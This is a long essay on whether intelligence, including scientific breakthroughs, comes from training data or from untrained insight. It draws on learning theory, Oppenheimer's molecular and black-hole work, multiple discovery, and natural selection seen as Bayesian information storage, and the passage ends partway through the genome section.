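# Is intelligence learned from data, or is it untrained insight? The roles of evolution, experience and search

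## The claim, its rival and what counts as training

Intelligence, in the broad sense that psychologists and computer scientists share, is the ability to solve problems, including new ones. People have long disagreed about where it comes from. One view is that a mind or machine learns about the world and uses that information later. Others hold that the greatest achievements, especially scientific breakthroughs, come from an insight that experience does not supply. The dispute was philosophical for most of its history. It became practical when engineers began building machines that get nearly all their abilities from data, because those machines should never produce a breakthrough if breakthroughs do not come from learning.

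Philosophers framed the question as a dispute over innate ideas, meaning ideas a person has from birth. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry, and the boy solves a geometrical problem. Plato concluded that the boy had the knowledge before birth and that the questions only brought it out. The boy did have some preparation, though, since he spoke Greek and could count, and Socrates leads him rather firmly. John Locke rejected innate ideas in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He argued that the newborn mind is a blank sheet and that all its ideas come from the senses. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that we learn only particular instances through the senses. We can see one apple and another make two apples, but we can't observe that one and one will always make two, so he argued that the mind must add something of its own.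 The mathematics of learning contains a modern version of this objection that is harder to answer.

### How a language model learns

Most of the present argument is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random, and developers then set them in two main stages.

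The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,024. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words. The network picks up the rules of grammar and the capital of France without anyone typing them in, because they help it predict the next word.

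The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so nobody has to supply solutions for it to copy. Given a mathematics problem, the model produces many attempted solutions, and a verifier scores them. A verifier is anything that can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program. The software then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

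### The claim and the reply to it

Sceptics cite J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In its strongest form, their argument starts from the premise that a machine that learns from data can only reproduce the patterns in that data. Oppenheimer could not have been trained on examples of atomic bombs, because none existed until his laboratory built them. They conclude that he used something other than training, and that a machine that has only training lacks it.

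Several writers have published similar arguments. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* argues that human feats of intelligence do not come from mechanically recombining what came before, and that neural networks do well between the examples they learned from and badly outside them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, holds that a language model cannot make the leap to new axioms that general relativity required. The sociologist of science Harry Collins concedes more in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that a computer can discover things no human has found, or could find, if it works in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules, as in protein folding. But he thinks frontier science is different because scientists meet unforeseen problems and have to invent new language for them together.

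Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gives the most exact version. According to The Decoder's article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he breaks discovery into producing different options, testing them and keeping what works. A system that only imitates its examples can produce new options, but it can't tell which are good, so the good ones get lost. Sutton also lists machines that he considers "capable of true creativity and true discovery", among them the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code, because each has some way of testing what it produces. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models are about mimicking people, while reinforcement learning is about understanding one's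 world. Developers now train language models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so his objection to imitation fits the first stage much better than the second.

The rival view is that every thought draws on earlier experience, including Oppenheimer's. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, argues that thinkers build each conclusion on earlier ones and can skip a step only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. In the author's example, a child learning multiplication starts with repeated addition, then memorises the table for single digits, then uses the table within a longer procedure for big numbers. Someone who saw only the last stage might attribute the child's speed to innate talent.

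The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* says that "we understand the old to forge paths into the new", which already gives the old a role. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each camp means by "training".

### Two meanings of "untrained"

"Untrained" can mean that the thinker had seen no examples of the answer, or that they had no relevant experience at all.

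In the first sense, the sceptics are right about Oppenheimer and everyone else who has discovered something, since an answer already available to copy would not have been a discovery. But ordinary arithmetic also meets this standard. Someone who multiplies 48,317 by 2,906 on paper has almost certainly never seen the product before, even though they were taught how to multiply. Never having seen an answer is therefore compatible with any amount of training in how to reach answers of that kind.

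Only the second sense would count against learning. To use it, a sceptic would need to find someone who made a breakthrough without schooling, colleagues, books or a lifetime of handling objects, and would still have to account for that person's body. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* imagines a network whose random starting weights happen, by near-impossible luck, to be exactly those of a fully trained model. The network would have all of the trained model's knowledge without having learned any of it. The author concludes that built-in and learned knowledge differ only in where they came from.

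In this dispute, training data means information from the past that shaped a system. It can arrive through evolution, lifetime experience, culture or a computer corpus, so a useful question about any piece of knowledge is how it reached the system. Inherited information is the part that natural selection stored in the genome and that development expresses in the growing body and brain.

The rival view also has a problem if "experience" covers everything that ever influenced a person or their ancestors. "Every thought draws on experience" is then true of any thought and predicts nothing. The view is informative only if someone can identify the specific earlier knowledge that went into a specific result and show that it was enough to make the result attainable.

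### Why data never settle an answer

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third from that. Every prediction has the same kind of gap, but here the missing information is so obvious that the example looks like a trick.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how evidence should change belief. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after the data is proportional to its probability before the data, multiplied by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the data. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d:

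P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the data came in. P(d | h) is the probability of seeing that data if h is true. P(d) is the overall probability of the data across all the hypotheses, and it only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The data cannot supply P(h), so the learner must already have it. Machine-learning researchers use the broader term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it sees the data.

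*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to show what happens when a learner has no reason to favour one rule over another. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. The learner wants a rule that predicts which kinds are tasty, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose it tries six of the eight kinds and none is tasty. Four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. Whatever the learner guesses about those two, it gets both right under one of the four rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. If the four rules are equally likely, its average score on the untried kinds is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

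Now the learner starts with an uneven prior, and the two untried kinds of bowl are the hot, bright ones. The learner gives one tenth of its belief to the rule "no bowl is tasty" and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 rules. After six bad breakfasts, Bayes' rule raises its belief in that rule from 10 per cent to about 90. A second learner, who gave the same one tenth to "a bowl is tasty exactly when it is hot and bright", becomes about 90 per cent sure of that rule from the same evidence, and so makes the opposite forecast about the untried bowls.

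David Wolpert and others proved general versions of the result in the 1990s under the name "no free lunch". In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) derive it by counting the functions that fit the data. If there are n possible inputs and k outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions still fit. At any unseen input, each of the k outputs is given by an equal number of these functions, so averaged over all of them, every learning method does exactly as well as guessing on unseen inputs.

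Machine learning plainly works, although this result, taken at face value, implies that it shouldn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving equal weight to every possible world amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. The theorem therefore describes how learners perform where learning is impossible, and nobody has justified assuming that the actual world is like that. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need this assumption, which is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely the learner is aligned with the real world.

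Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot get its bias from earlier problems alone, because the same counting argument applies one level up. If each whole problem is treated as a single data point, past problems leave every possible next problem equally open, unless the learner already favours some ways for problems to resemble each other. Without such a preference, the success of simple rules on the last hundred problems is no reason to try a simple rule on the next. Meta-learning, in which an outer learning process shapes how an inner one learns, therefore doesn't explain where the first bias comes from. They reason the same way about evolution, where the outcome of selection depends on which variants were there to begin with.

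An appeal to simplicity does not settle the question by itself either. In another of their examples, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and almost anyone would guess that it gives 0 for 0. A certain cubic formula fits the three points just as well and gives 9. Simplicity depends on the language of description, and although the first guess naturally seems simpler, some language makes the cubic shorter. They propose favouring accessible answers, meaning those that a short program can reach using all the information the learner already has. They argue that nature favoured such answers from the start, because simple computations arise by chance in chemistry more often than complicated ones. This is as much a philosophical position as a theorem, and other researchers dispute this way of justifying induction.

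Believers in untrained insight are right that data alone never produced a discovery, and Leibniz was right that the mind must add something. But that addition is not unique to genius, since even a spam filter needs an inductive bias. Language models have inductive biases too. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) cites experiments in which different network designs, given the same ambiguous examples, settled on different rules, some hierarchical and some linear. It adds that laboratories have tried enormous numbers of models and kept the ones that scored best, so the surviving models' biases are themselves a product of selection. Human scientists seldom write down their priors. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that these priors enter through the scientists' choice of which hypothesis to test next. Much of what people call insight may lie in that choice.

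### New results without new data

The third sibling is a case of missing information. A person can also have all the information and still lack the answer because they haven't yet worked it out.

Mathematics is the clearest case. A theorem follows from its axioms, so in one sense anyone who accepts the axioms has already accepted the theorem. The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that the Pythagorean theorem asserts "nothing that is objectively or theoretically new" beyond the postulates, though it may be new to the reader. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because if deduction gave us nothing new, nobody could explain why mathematicians bother with it. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) argues that this account leaves out the effort deduction takes. Many proofs require the reasoner to suppose something the premises do not contain, work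 out what follows, and then drop the supposition, as in an argument by cases. The more deeply a proof nests such suppositions, the more computation it takes to find, and computer scientists widely believe that no method can find proofs efficiently for every problem, even in the simplest branch of logic.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed to solve it, but twenty cities already allow about 61 quadrillion round trips, and the author estimates that the work for a couple of hundred would outlast the universe. That is true of trying every route, but cleverer methods have found the exact best tour for some maps with tens of thousands of cities. This correction strengthens the example, because a better idea of where to look may be enough to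 make a hopeless search feasible, without any new facts about the map.

Measures of information that ignore how much computation is needed don't capture this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules and a reinforcement-learning procedure, with no human games to study. The classical definition measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Because the rules and procedure are both short, AlphaZero's large network would contain almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues find this absurd. They define a new quantity, epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and which computation can increase.

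Ebtekar and colleagues, on the other hand, prove that no algorithm can create information about data it has not seen. The two results are compatible because Ebtekar and colleagues assume an ideal learner with infinite computation. They remark that, with that much computation, perhaps Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But thinkers have finite lifetimes, so a result can follow from what is already known and still be new to everyone alive.

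That weakens the inference from novelty to untrained insight. An answer can be absent from everything a physicist had read and still follow from it. The physicist may have derived it from known equations after months of work. Or it may have needed a measurement that nobody had made, in which case no amount of thinking would have been enough. Finding out which happened requires going through the discovery's sources.

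## What Oppenheimer's discoveries drew on

Other people made the discoveries behind the atomic bomb, so it is a poor example of an Oppenheimer breakthrough. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process now called fission. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element could sustain one. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued in Britain in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

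Oppenheimer contributed to the atomic bomb mainly by directing the Los Alamos laboratory from 1943 to 1945. His Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez later recalled that when Oppenheimer first heard the news of fission, he called it impossible and gave theoretical reasons. Alvarez then showed him the pulses on an oscilloscope, and within 15 minutes Oppenheimer had accepted the result and seen that it might lead to bombs. He reasoned very quickly, but he started from someone else's experiment.

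His own physics is a fairer test. His two most notable results are a 1927 method for calculating the energies of molecules and the first detailed account, published in 1939, of a star collapsing into what we now call a black hole.

### The training

Oppenheimer described his education to the historian Thomas Kuhn in a 1963 interview that appears in the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2025). He began with a box of labelled minerals from his grandfather, and a gifted schoolteacher then got him excited about chemistry. At Harvard he took as many courses as the rules allowed and sat in on two or three more. In his first year he asked the physics department for graduate standing and sent a list of the books he had read. According to a story Oppenheimer thought might be apocryphal, one professor replied that he was obviously lying about having read them but deserved a doctorate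 for knowing the titles. He called what he got from Harvard "a very quick, superficial, eager familiarization with some parts of physics", with enormous gaps.

Oppenheimer went to Cambridge in 1925 to do experiments, and spent much of the year making thin films of beryllium. He was bad at this work, and gained more from the people around him. He heard them discussing Werner Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics within months of its publication, and started reading the journals as soon as he could get them. The physicist Ralph Fowler pointed out that the old quantum theory gave wrong results for band spectra, the crowded groups of lines in the light that molecules emit, and suggested that he learn Paul Dirac's new methods and apply them to the problem. This work became his first paper. Max Born, who led theoretical physics at Göttingen, then invited him there.

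According to Physics Today's *Oppenheimer reflects on his early career* (2026), Oppenheimer joined "a little community of people" at Göttingen who gave him some taste in physics. He doubted he would have acquired it "if I'd been locked up in a room". When Kuhn asked how he had picked up his mathematics, he said he had learned a good deal of it simply "by being with people".

He was recalling this nearly forty years later, and Physics Today notes that he glossed over how unhappy he had been in Cambridge. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what he owed to others.

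### Molecules in 1927

A molecule contains several nuclei and usually many electrons, all attracting and repelling each other, yet its spectrum looks orderly. The energy steps are large when the electrons rearrange, smaller when the nuclei vibrate, and smallest when the whole molecule rotates. Physicists wanted to derive this pattern from the new quantum mechanics, which was then about a year old.

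The solution relies on nuclei being much heavier than electrons. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the nuclei move slowly while the electrons adjust almost at once. In its modern form, the method first holds the nuclei still and calculates the energy of the electrons. Repeating this for each arrangement of the nuclei produces an energy landscape, which determines how the nuclei move. The lowest point of the landscape gives the shape of the molecule.

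Born and Oppenheimer (1927) made this systematic with a power series, a sum of ever smaller corrections. The small quantity in the series is

κ = (m/M)^(1/4)

where m is the mass of an electron and M the average mass of a nucleus. The energy of the electrons comes first, vibration enters at κ², and rotation at κ⁴. For hydrogen κ is about 0.15, so vibrational energies should be roughly a fortieth of the electronic ones, and rotational energies roughly a two-thousandth.

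Most of this was already available in Göttingen. Erwin Schrödinger had published the equation in 1926. The technique was perturbation theory, which means solving an easier problem exactly and then adding corrections for whatever was left out. Astronomers had developed it to handle the small pulls of the planets on each other. *Max Born's Vorlesungen über Atommechanik, Erster Band*, a history of Born's earlier textbook, lists a 53-page chapter on it, and Wolfgang Pauli's review of the textbook singled out vibrating and rotating two-atom molecules as one of its examples. Born and Heisenberg had already tried an expansion in the mass ratio in 1924, using the older quantum theory, in a paper with the same title as the 1927 one.

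Oppenheimer's contribution was to see how the separation should work in the new theory. He told Kuhn that he wrote it up in four or five pages and that Born, horrified by the brevity, wrote about thirty. The paper is still Oppenheimer's most cited work, and it is hard to find anything untrained in it. Fowler had set him to work on molecular spectra, and he moved to Born's group just after Schrödinger supplied the equation. Born had written the textbook on the technique.

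### The collapsing star

The 1939 paper is a better case for the sceptics, since nobody had observed anything like the object it describes. It drew first on earlier work about what happens to a star when its fuel runs out. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (Bonolis, 2017) traces this work to Fowler, who had also sent Oppenheimer to molecular spectra. In 1926 Fowler explained why burnt-out stars called white dwarfs don't collapse under their own weight. Two electrons can't occupy the same quantum state, so electrons packed tightly together exert a pressure even when cold. In the early 1930s Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and Lev Landau each found that this pressure can't support a star heavier than about one and a half Suns.

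In February 1938 Landau suggested that stars might get their energy from a dense core of neutrons. Oppenheimer, who read everything Landau published, decided with his colleague Robert Serber that Landau had estimated the minimum mass of such a core wrongly. He then asked his student George Volkoff to help find the maximum. Landau's earlier work, using Newton's theory of gravity, gave about six solar masses. In *On Massive Neutron Cores* (1939), Oppenheimer and Volkoff used Einstein's theory instead, with Volkoff doing the calculations on a desk calculator, and got 0.7. Better nuclear physics has since raised the figure to more than two, but there is still a limit. Above their limit, Oppenheimer and Volkoff could find no static state for the core. Either they had misjudged how matter behaves at such densities, or the star would keep contracting indefinitely.

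The second ingredient was the theory of gravity itself. Einstein's equations of 1915 relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy present. Karl Schwarzschild had solved them in 1916 for the empty space around a round mass m. His formula contains a special distance, the gravitational radius:

r₀ = 2Gm/c²

where G is the strength of gravity and c the speed of light. It is about 3 kilometres for the Sun. Something seemed to go badly wrong with the formula at r₀, but ordinary stars are so much larger that nobody had to worry about it.

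The third came from Richard Tolman, a physical chemist turned cosmologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and a close friend of Oppenheimer's. Georges Lemaître, who had spent two months at Caltech in the early 1930s, had solved Einstein's equations for a round cloud of "dust", meaning matter with no pressure. Tolman published on the same solution in 1934. Both men were thinking about the universe as a whole.

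Oppenheimer and Snyder (1939), in *On Continued Gravitational Contraction*, put these together. Hartland Snyder was another of Oppenheimer's students. They admitted that they could not solve the equations for a star with pressure, so they set the pressure to zero, and they thanked Tolman for letting them use part of his derivation. They also took over his trick of using coordinates that travel with the matter. Each particle keeps a fixed label R, which is its starting distance from the centre, and carries its own clock, which reads τ. For a uniform ball of dust their solution comes down to

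r = R(1 − τ/T)^(2/3)

where r is the particle's distance from the centre and T depends only on the density at the start. Every particle reaches the centre at τ = T, so for somebody falling with the star the whole thing is over in a finite time. Oppenheimer and Snyder put it at about a day for a star that starts with the density of water. Their own formula actually gives about fifteen minutes, but nothing in the argument depends on the difference.

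For a distant observer, however, the surface never reaches r₀. Schwarzschild's solution holds outside the star, so they matched it to the dust at the surface. When the surface is close to r₀, an observer there would measure it falling at nearly the speed of light. Measured by a distant clock, the fall is slower by a factor of 1 − r₀/r. This factor shrinks as the surface approaches r₀, so whenever the remaining gap halves, the speed roughly halves too, and the gap never closes. For a star with the mass of the Sun, the gap shrinks to about a third of its size every ten microseconds. The light from the surface gets redder and can escape only within a narrowing cone, until "only its gravitational field persists", as they put it.

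### How much of that was new

Oppenheimer's discoveries drew on less than one might think. The nuclear physicist George Gamow had written in 1937 that compression would continue without end above the limiting mass. In August 1938 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky had concluded that a star at its gravitational radius could have practically no physical communication with the rest of the universe. John Synge had described a cloud of particles collapsing through that radius in 1934. Lemaître had already shown that the problem at the gravitational radius, r₀, comes from the choice of coordinates, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole although nothing strange happens to the ground there. Bonolis describes all of this work.

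Nobody had followed one star's collapse all the way through, inside and out, with a single exact solution. In that solution, the star's surface crosses r₀ in a finite time by a clock falling with it but never quite reaches r₀ by a distant clock, so the two accounts can both be right. Nor had anyone systematically treated Schwarzschild's radius as a size to which an actual star might shrink.

This is recombination, which means making something new from known parts. Beckedorff and Misner (1962), in *Terminal Configurations of Stellar Evolution*, later explicitly described the collapse as two familiar solutions matched together. Inside the star, spacetime is that of a small contracting universe of dust, and outside it is Schwarzschild's solution for empty space. Joining the parts also took judgement. Real stars have pressure and rotate, but Oppenheimer and Snyder left out both, openly stating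 that they believed, but had not shown, that the main conclusion would still hold.

Oppenheimer and his collaborators had no data on black holes, and no observation confirmed their results in the years that followed. Zel'dovich and Novikov wrote in 1965 that astronomers had almost forgotten the papers. In this sense the sceptics are right that the discovery did not come from anyone's experience of black holes. But it followed from equations more than twenty years old, together with a question that the previous decade of work on stars had made hard to avoid.

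### What Oppenheimer thought

Oppenheimer took up the question himself in *Analogy in Science*, a 1955 lecture to the American Psychological Association that its journal printed the following year. He said that we cannot deal with something new "except on the basis of the familiar and the old-fashioned". He thought that scientists have nothing else to work with, so he wasn't recommending caution. Even surprise depends on the familiar, because nobody can be surprised without an expectation of what should have happened.

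Oppenheimer used "analogy" to mean a similarity of structure between things that are otherwise very different. His first example from atomic physics was the wave. People knew waves in water, and then found that sound waves can also cancel or reinforce each other and blur around small obstacles. Light does this too, so physicists expected that some material must be waving, as air does for sound, but they found only changing electric and magnetic fields. Nothing measurable corresponds directly to the waves of quantum mechanics, but they still add and cancel in the same way. Oppenheimer said that at each stage the first workers made the new theory too much like the last one, and then found the "disanalogy" that let them keep what was right. He put it more bluntly in a recording of the talk, *New directions in social sciences; Analogy in science*, saying that one first approaches new things "by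 supposing that you have seen them before" and then looks for exactly where the mistake lies.

The 1939 paper fits this description well, whether or not Oppenheimer and Snyder thought of it that way. A collapsing star is like a contracting universe, except that the star has an outside, and most of the interesting physics comes from that difference.

The lecture is Oppenheimer's own account of discovery, and scientists may describe their own thinking inaccurately. He thought truth had to come from analysis and experience, so analogy alone was not enough, and he stressed how much measurement had gone into correcting each of his examples. He also thought loneliness was essential to the really decisive thoughts. The lecture doesn't fully explain how a person notices where an analogy fails. Still, he described discovery as working from old ideas, which counts against citing him as proof of untrained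 insight.

### Other people with the same idea

People should make the same discovery independently more often if discoveries depend on what their field already knows than if they come from a rare personal gift.

B. Datt, a little-known relativist at Presidency College in Calcutta, published a paper on dust solutions in a German journal in 1938. He had finished it in September 1937, according to *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020). Narlikar, in *General Relativity and Astrophysics*, says that Datt anticipated Oppenheimer and Snyder's 1939 paper by a year. But Krasiński (1999), in *Editor's Note*, finds that all but one of Datt's solutions were already known in 1938, some of them in a different form. One of the known solutions was the same uniform dust that fills Oppenheimer and Snyder's star. The exception was new and about thirty years ahead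 of its time, but Datt dismissed it as having little physical significance. Krasiński concludes that solving Einstein's equations is easier and less important than interpreting the solution.

Datt therefore counts as a co-discoverer of the mathematics, after Lemaître and Tolman, but probably not of the black hole. The equations of an expanding universe, from the same field, are a clearer case of co-discovery. Alexander Friedmann found them in 1922, Lemaître in 1927, and V. V. Narlikar, a research student in Cambridge, in 1930–31. Narlikar was about to publish when his supervisor received Lemaître's paper.

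Different people often make the same discovery independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture contains the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. Robert Merton studied 264 cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He suggested that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries appear to have been made only once because rivals gave up after hearing the news. He still saw a role for genius, and described a great scientist as someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many different people to make.

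The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton read the same lists differently in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). Suppose that many people attempt each possible discovery and that each attempt has a small, independent chance of success. If the average is one success per discovery, the chance of exactly k successes is

P(k) = 1/(e × k!)

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. Nobody makes the discovery in 37 per cent of cases, one person does in another 37, two do in 18 and three in 6. There should be about three times as many doubles as triples, and four times as many triples as quadruples. Merton's list has 179, 51 and 17, which is fairly close. So multiples can turn up in these proportions without any discovery being inevitable, and plenty of discoveries that were within reach go unmade.

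The fit is worse for discoveries that many people made. Merton's list has eleven that six or more people made, where this formula would predict fewer than one. Presumably some discoveries were riper than others. The lists also depend on judging whether two results are the same, and Datt's case shows that this can be hard. None of this favours untrained insight, though. The chances Simonton describes are those of people who already know the field, and a person who had never heard of Einstein's equations would have had no chance of solving them.

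### Similar training, different results

It is hard to explain Oppenheimer's discoveries by his training, because other people with similar training did not make them. Gamow is the strongest counterexample. He had learned about expanding universes from Friedmann's lectures, was one of the leading nuclear physicists of his time, and knew that heavy stars had no stable end state. Yet in late 1938 he concluded that a collapsing star would spin faster and break into pieces small enough to survive as white dwarfs. Tolman had the dust solution and was discussing neutron cores with Oppenheimer. Einstein knew the equations as well as anyone, and *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) recounts that in 1939 he argued that nature could never produce Schwarzschild's singular radius. He considered particles circling under their own gravity, which left out the case where everything falls in.

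The experience that these physicists shared was not enough to produce the discovery. A difference in experience is a convincing explanation in Zwicky's case, because Bonolis judges that he did not know enough nuclear physics or general relativity to treat the problem rigorously. But assuming that their experience must always have differed somewhere is worthless as a general answer, because it would fit any result.

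Something else made the difference. It may have been the prior each of them started with, since Gamow found it natural to expect the star to break up, while Oppenheimer was willing to see what happened if it didn't. The choice of problem may also have mattered, along with having a capable student free to work on it. Native talent surely mattered too. Oppenheimer was extraordinarily quick, and nobody has shown that quickness comes entirely from schooling.

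Luck is easy to underrate. If a hundred physicists with identical training and ability each had an independent one per cent chance of making a certain discovery, there would be a 37 per cent chance that exactly one of them made it. Historians would then look for what set that physicist apart, even though the only difference was luck.

The differences also appear within a single career. In 1930 Oppenheimer showed that a puzzling particle in Dirac's theory of the electron could not be the proton, as Dirac had hoped, because it had to be as light as the electron. He had the training and talent then too, but he did not go on to predict a new particle. Dirac did so the following year, and Carl Anderson found it in 1932 at Caltech, where Oppenheimer taught for part of each year.

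## How natural selection stores information and how much the genome holds

Some of Oppenheimer's quickness was probably inborn. The genome, the full set of DNA a person inherits from their parents, shapes how inborn abilities develop. To trace a discovery to its sources, we therefore have to ask how information gets into the genome and how much the genome can hold.

In 1838 Charles Darwin saw that his theory offered an answer to Plato. He recorded in a private notebook Plato's view that our "necessary ideas" come from the soul's existence before birth, and added "read monkeys for preexistence". The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz developed the idea in a 1941 essay on Immanuel Kant, who had argued that the mind brings space, time and causality to experience rather than learning them from it. Lorenz agreed that no individual learns them, but thought the species had learned them. A fish develops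 fins suited to water before it hatches because its ancestors lived in water, and Lorenz thought our basic ways of ordering experience fit the world for the same reason.

This is only a slogan until somebody explains how a species, which has no brain, could learn anything.

### Selection as Bayes' rule

Many genes come in several variants. If fitness means the average number of surviving offspring, a variant's share of the population changes in each generation like this:

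new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

This is Bayes' rule with different names, as *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) points out. The variant corresponds to a hypothesis, its share to the probability of that hypothesis, and its fitness to how strongly the hypothesis predicted the data. The average fitness corresponds to P(d), which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

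Suppose 1 per cent of a population carries a variant that gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring. After one generation its share is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.1 per cent. The odds, meaning the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, grow by a factor of exactly 1.1 each generation. They start at 1 to 99, and 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97, so after roughly 48 generations half the population carries the variant. A Bayesian who began with 1 per cent belief in a hypothesis, and then made 48 observations that each favoured it by 1.1 to 1, would also end up at about 50 per cent.

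The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information gained as minus the logarithm of the probability that the same change would have happened by chance. A variant with no effect on fitness drifts at random until it either vanishes or spreads to the whole population (fixation). If it starts at 1 per cent, it has a one in a hundred chance of reaching fixation. When selection takes a variant from 1 per cent to fixation, it therefore stores log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, measured on the same scale as the penalty in pretraining.

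The stored information is about the environment. Genes for a white coat, for example, carry information about snow and stop being useful if the snow disappears. Adami (2011) notes in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* that a population can lose information when its environment changes.

The match with Bayes' rule is exact only for an idealised population. In a real population, a new mutation with a 10 per cent advantage dies out by chance more than four times in five, usually while only a few individuals carry it. The formula also describes only how selection sorts variants, not how mutation and sex produce them.

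Selection can still improve an inductive bias just by sorting existing variants. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated populations in which each type followed a rule for turning an environmental cue, such as temperature, into a trait. Some rules had more adjustable numbers than others. In any single generation, the fittest type usually had one of the most complicated rules, but that rule had mostly fitted the chance conditions of that generation, and a different complicated rule did best in the next. Over many generations, the rules that won were about as complicated as the environment, even though the simulation didn't penalize complexity. All the rules were present from the start, so the simulation doesn't show how new ones arise.

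### How fast a species can gain information

The formula for a variant's share also suggests a limit on how fast natural selection can store information. Each generation, the variant's share is multiplied by the ratio of its fitness to the average, which adds the base-2 logarithm of that ratio in bits. In the example, this is at most log₂(1.1), or 0.14 bits, and it shrinks as the variant spreads and raises the average fitness. Faster gains need bigger differences in the number of surviving offspring, and the number of offspring an animal can have limits those differences.

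Kimura estimated how much selection a typical population undergoes, and his figure corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that selection has accumulated around 100 million bits of information, or 12 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a later postscript. If each pair has N offspring and two survive on average, a variant's share can grow at most N/2-fold in a generation, even if selection decides every death. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, therefore puts the limit at about

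log₂(N/2) bits per generation

Selection can add 1 bit per generation with four offspring per pair, and 3 bits with sixteen. That total also has to cover limbs and immune systems, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than 1 bit per generation. Two million years is about 100,000 human generations. If he is right, everything selection added to the brain's design while the human brain was expanding would fit in 12 kilobytes. Worden counts only information that shows up in observable traits, and he admits his derivation is not rigorous.

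The physicist David MacKay got a very different figure for species that reproduce sexually. His *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2002) treats the genome as a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good bits. In each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains only about 1 bit per generation, because random changes to a mostly good genome do more harm than good. With sex, children take a random half of their bits from each parent. They are on average as fit as their parents, but their fitness varies by an amount that grows with √G. When the less fit half dies, average fitness therefore rises by an amount on the order of √G, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

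MacKay thought the slower limit, 1 bit per generation, was hard to reconcile with the difference between humans and apes. He allowed 400,000 generations since the two lines separated, which gives 400,000 bits. Writing down the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA takes about 700 million bits. He acknowledged that many of those differences presumably do nothing, but he doubted that this could account for a factor of more than a thousand.

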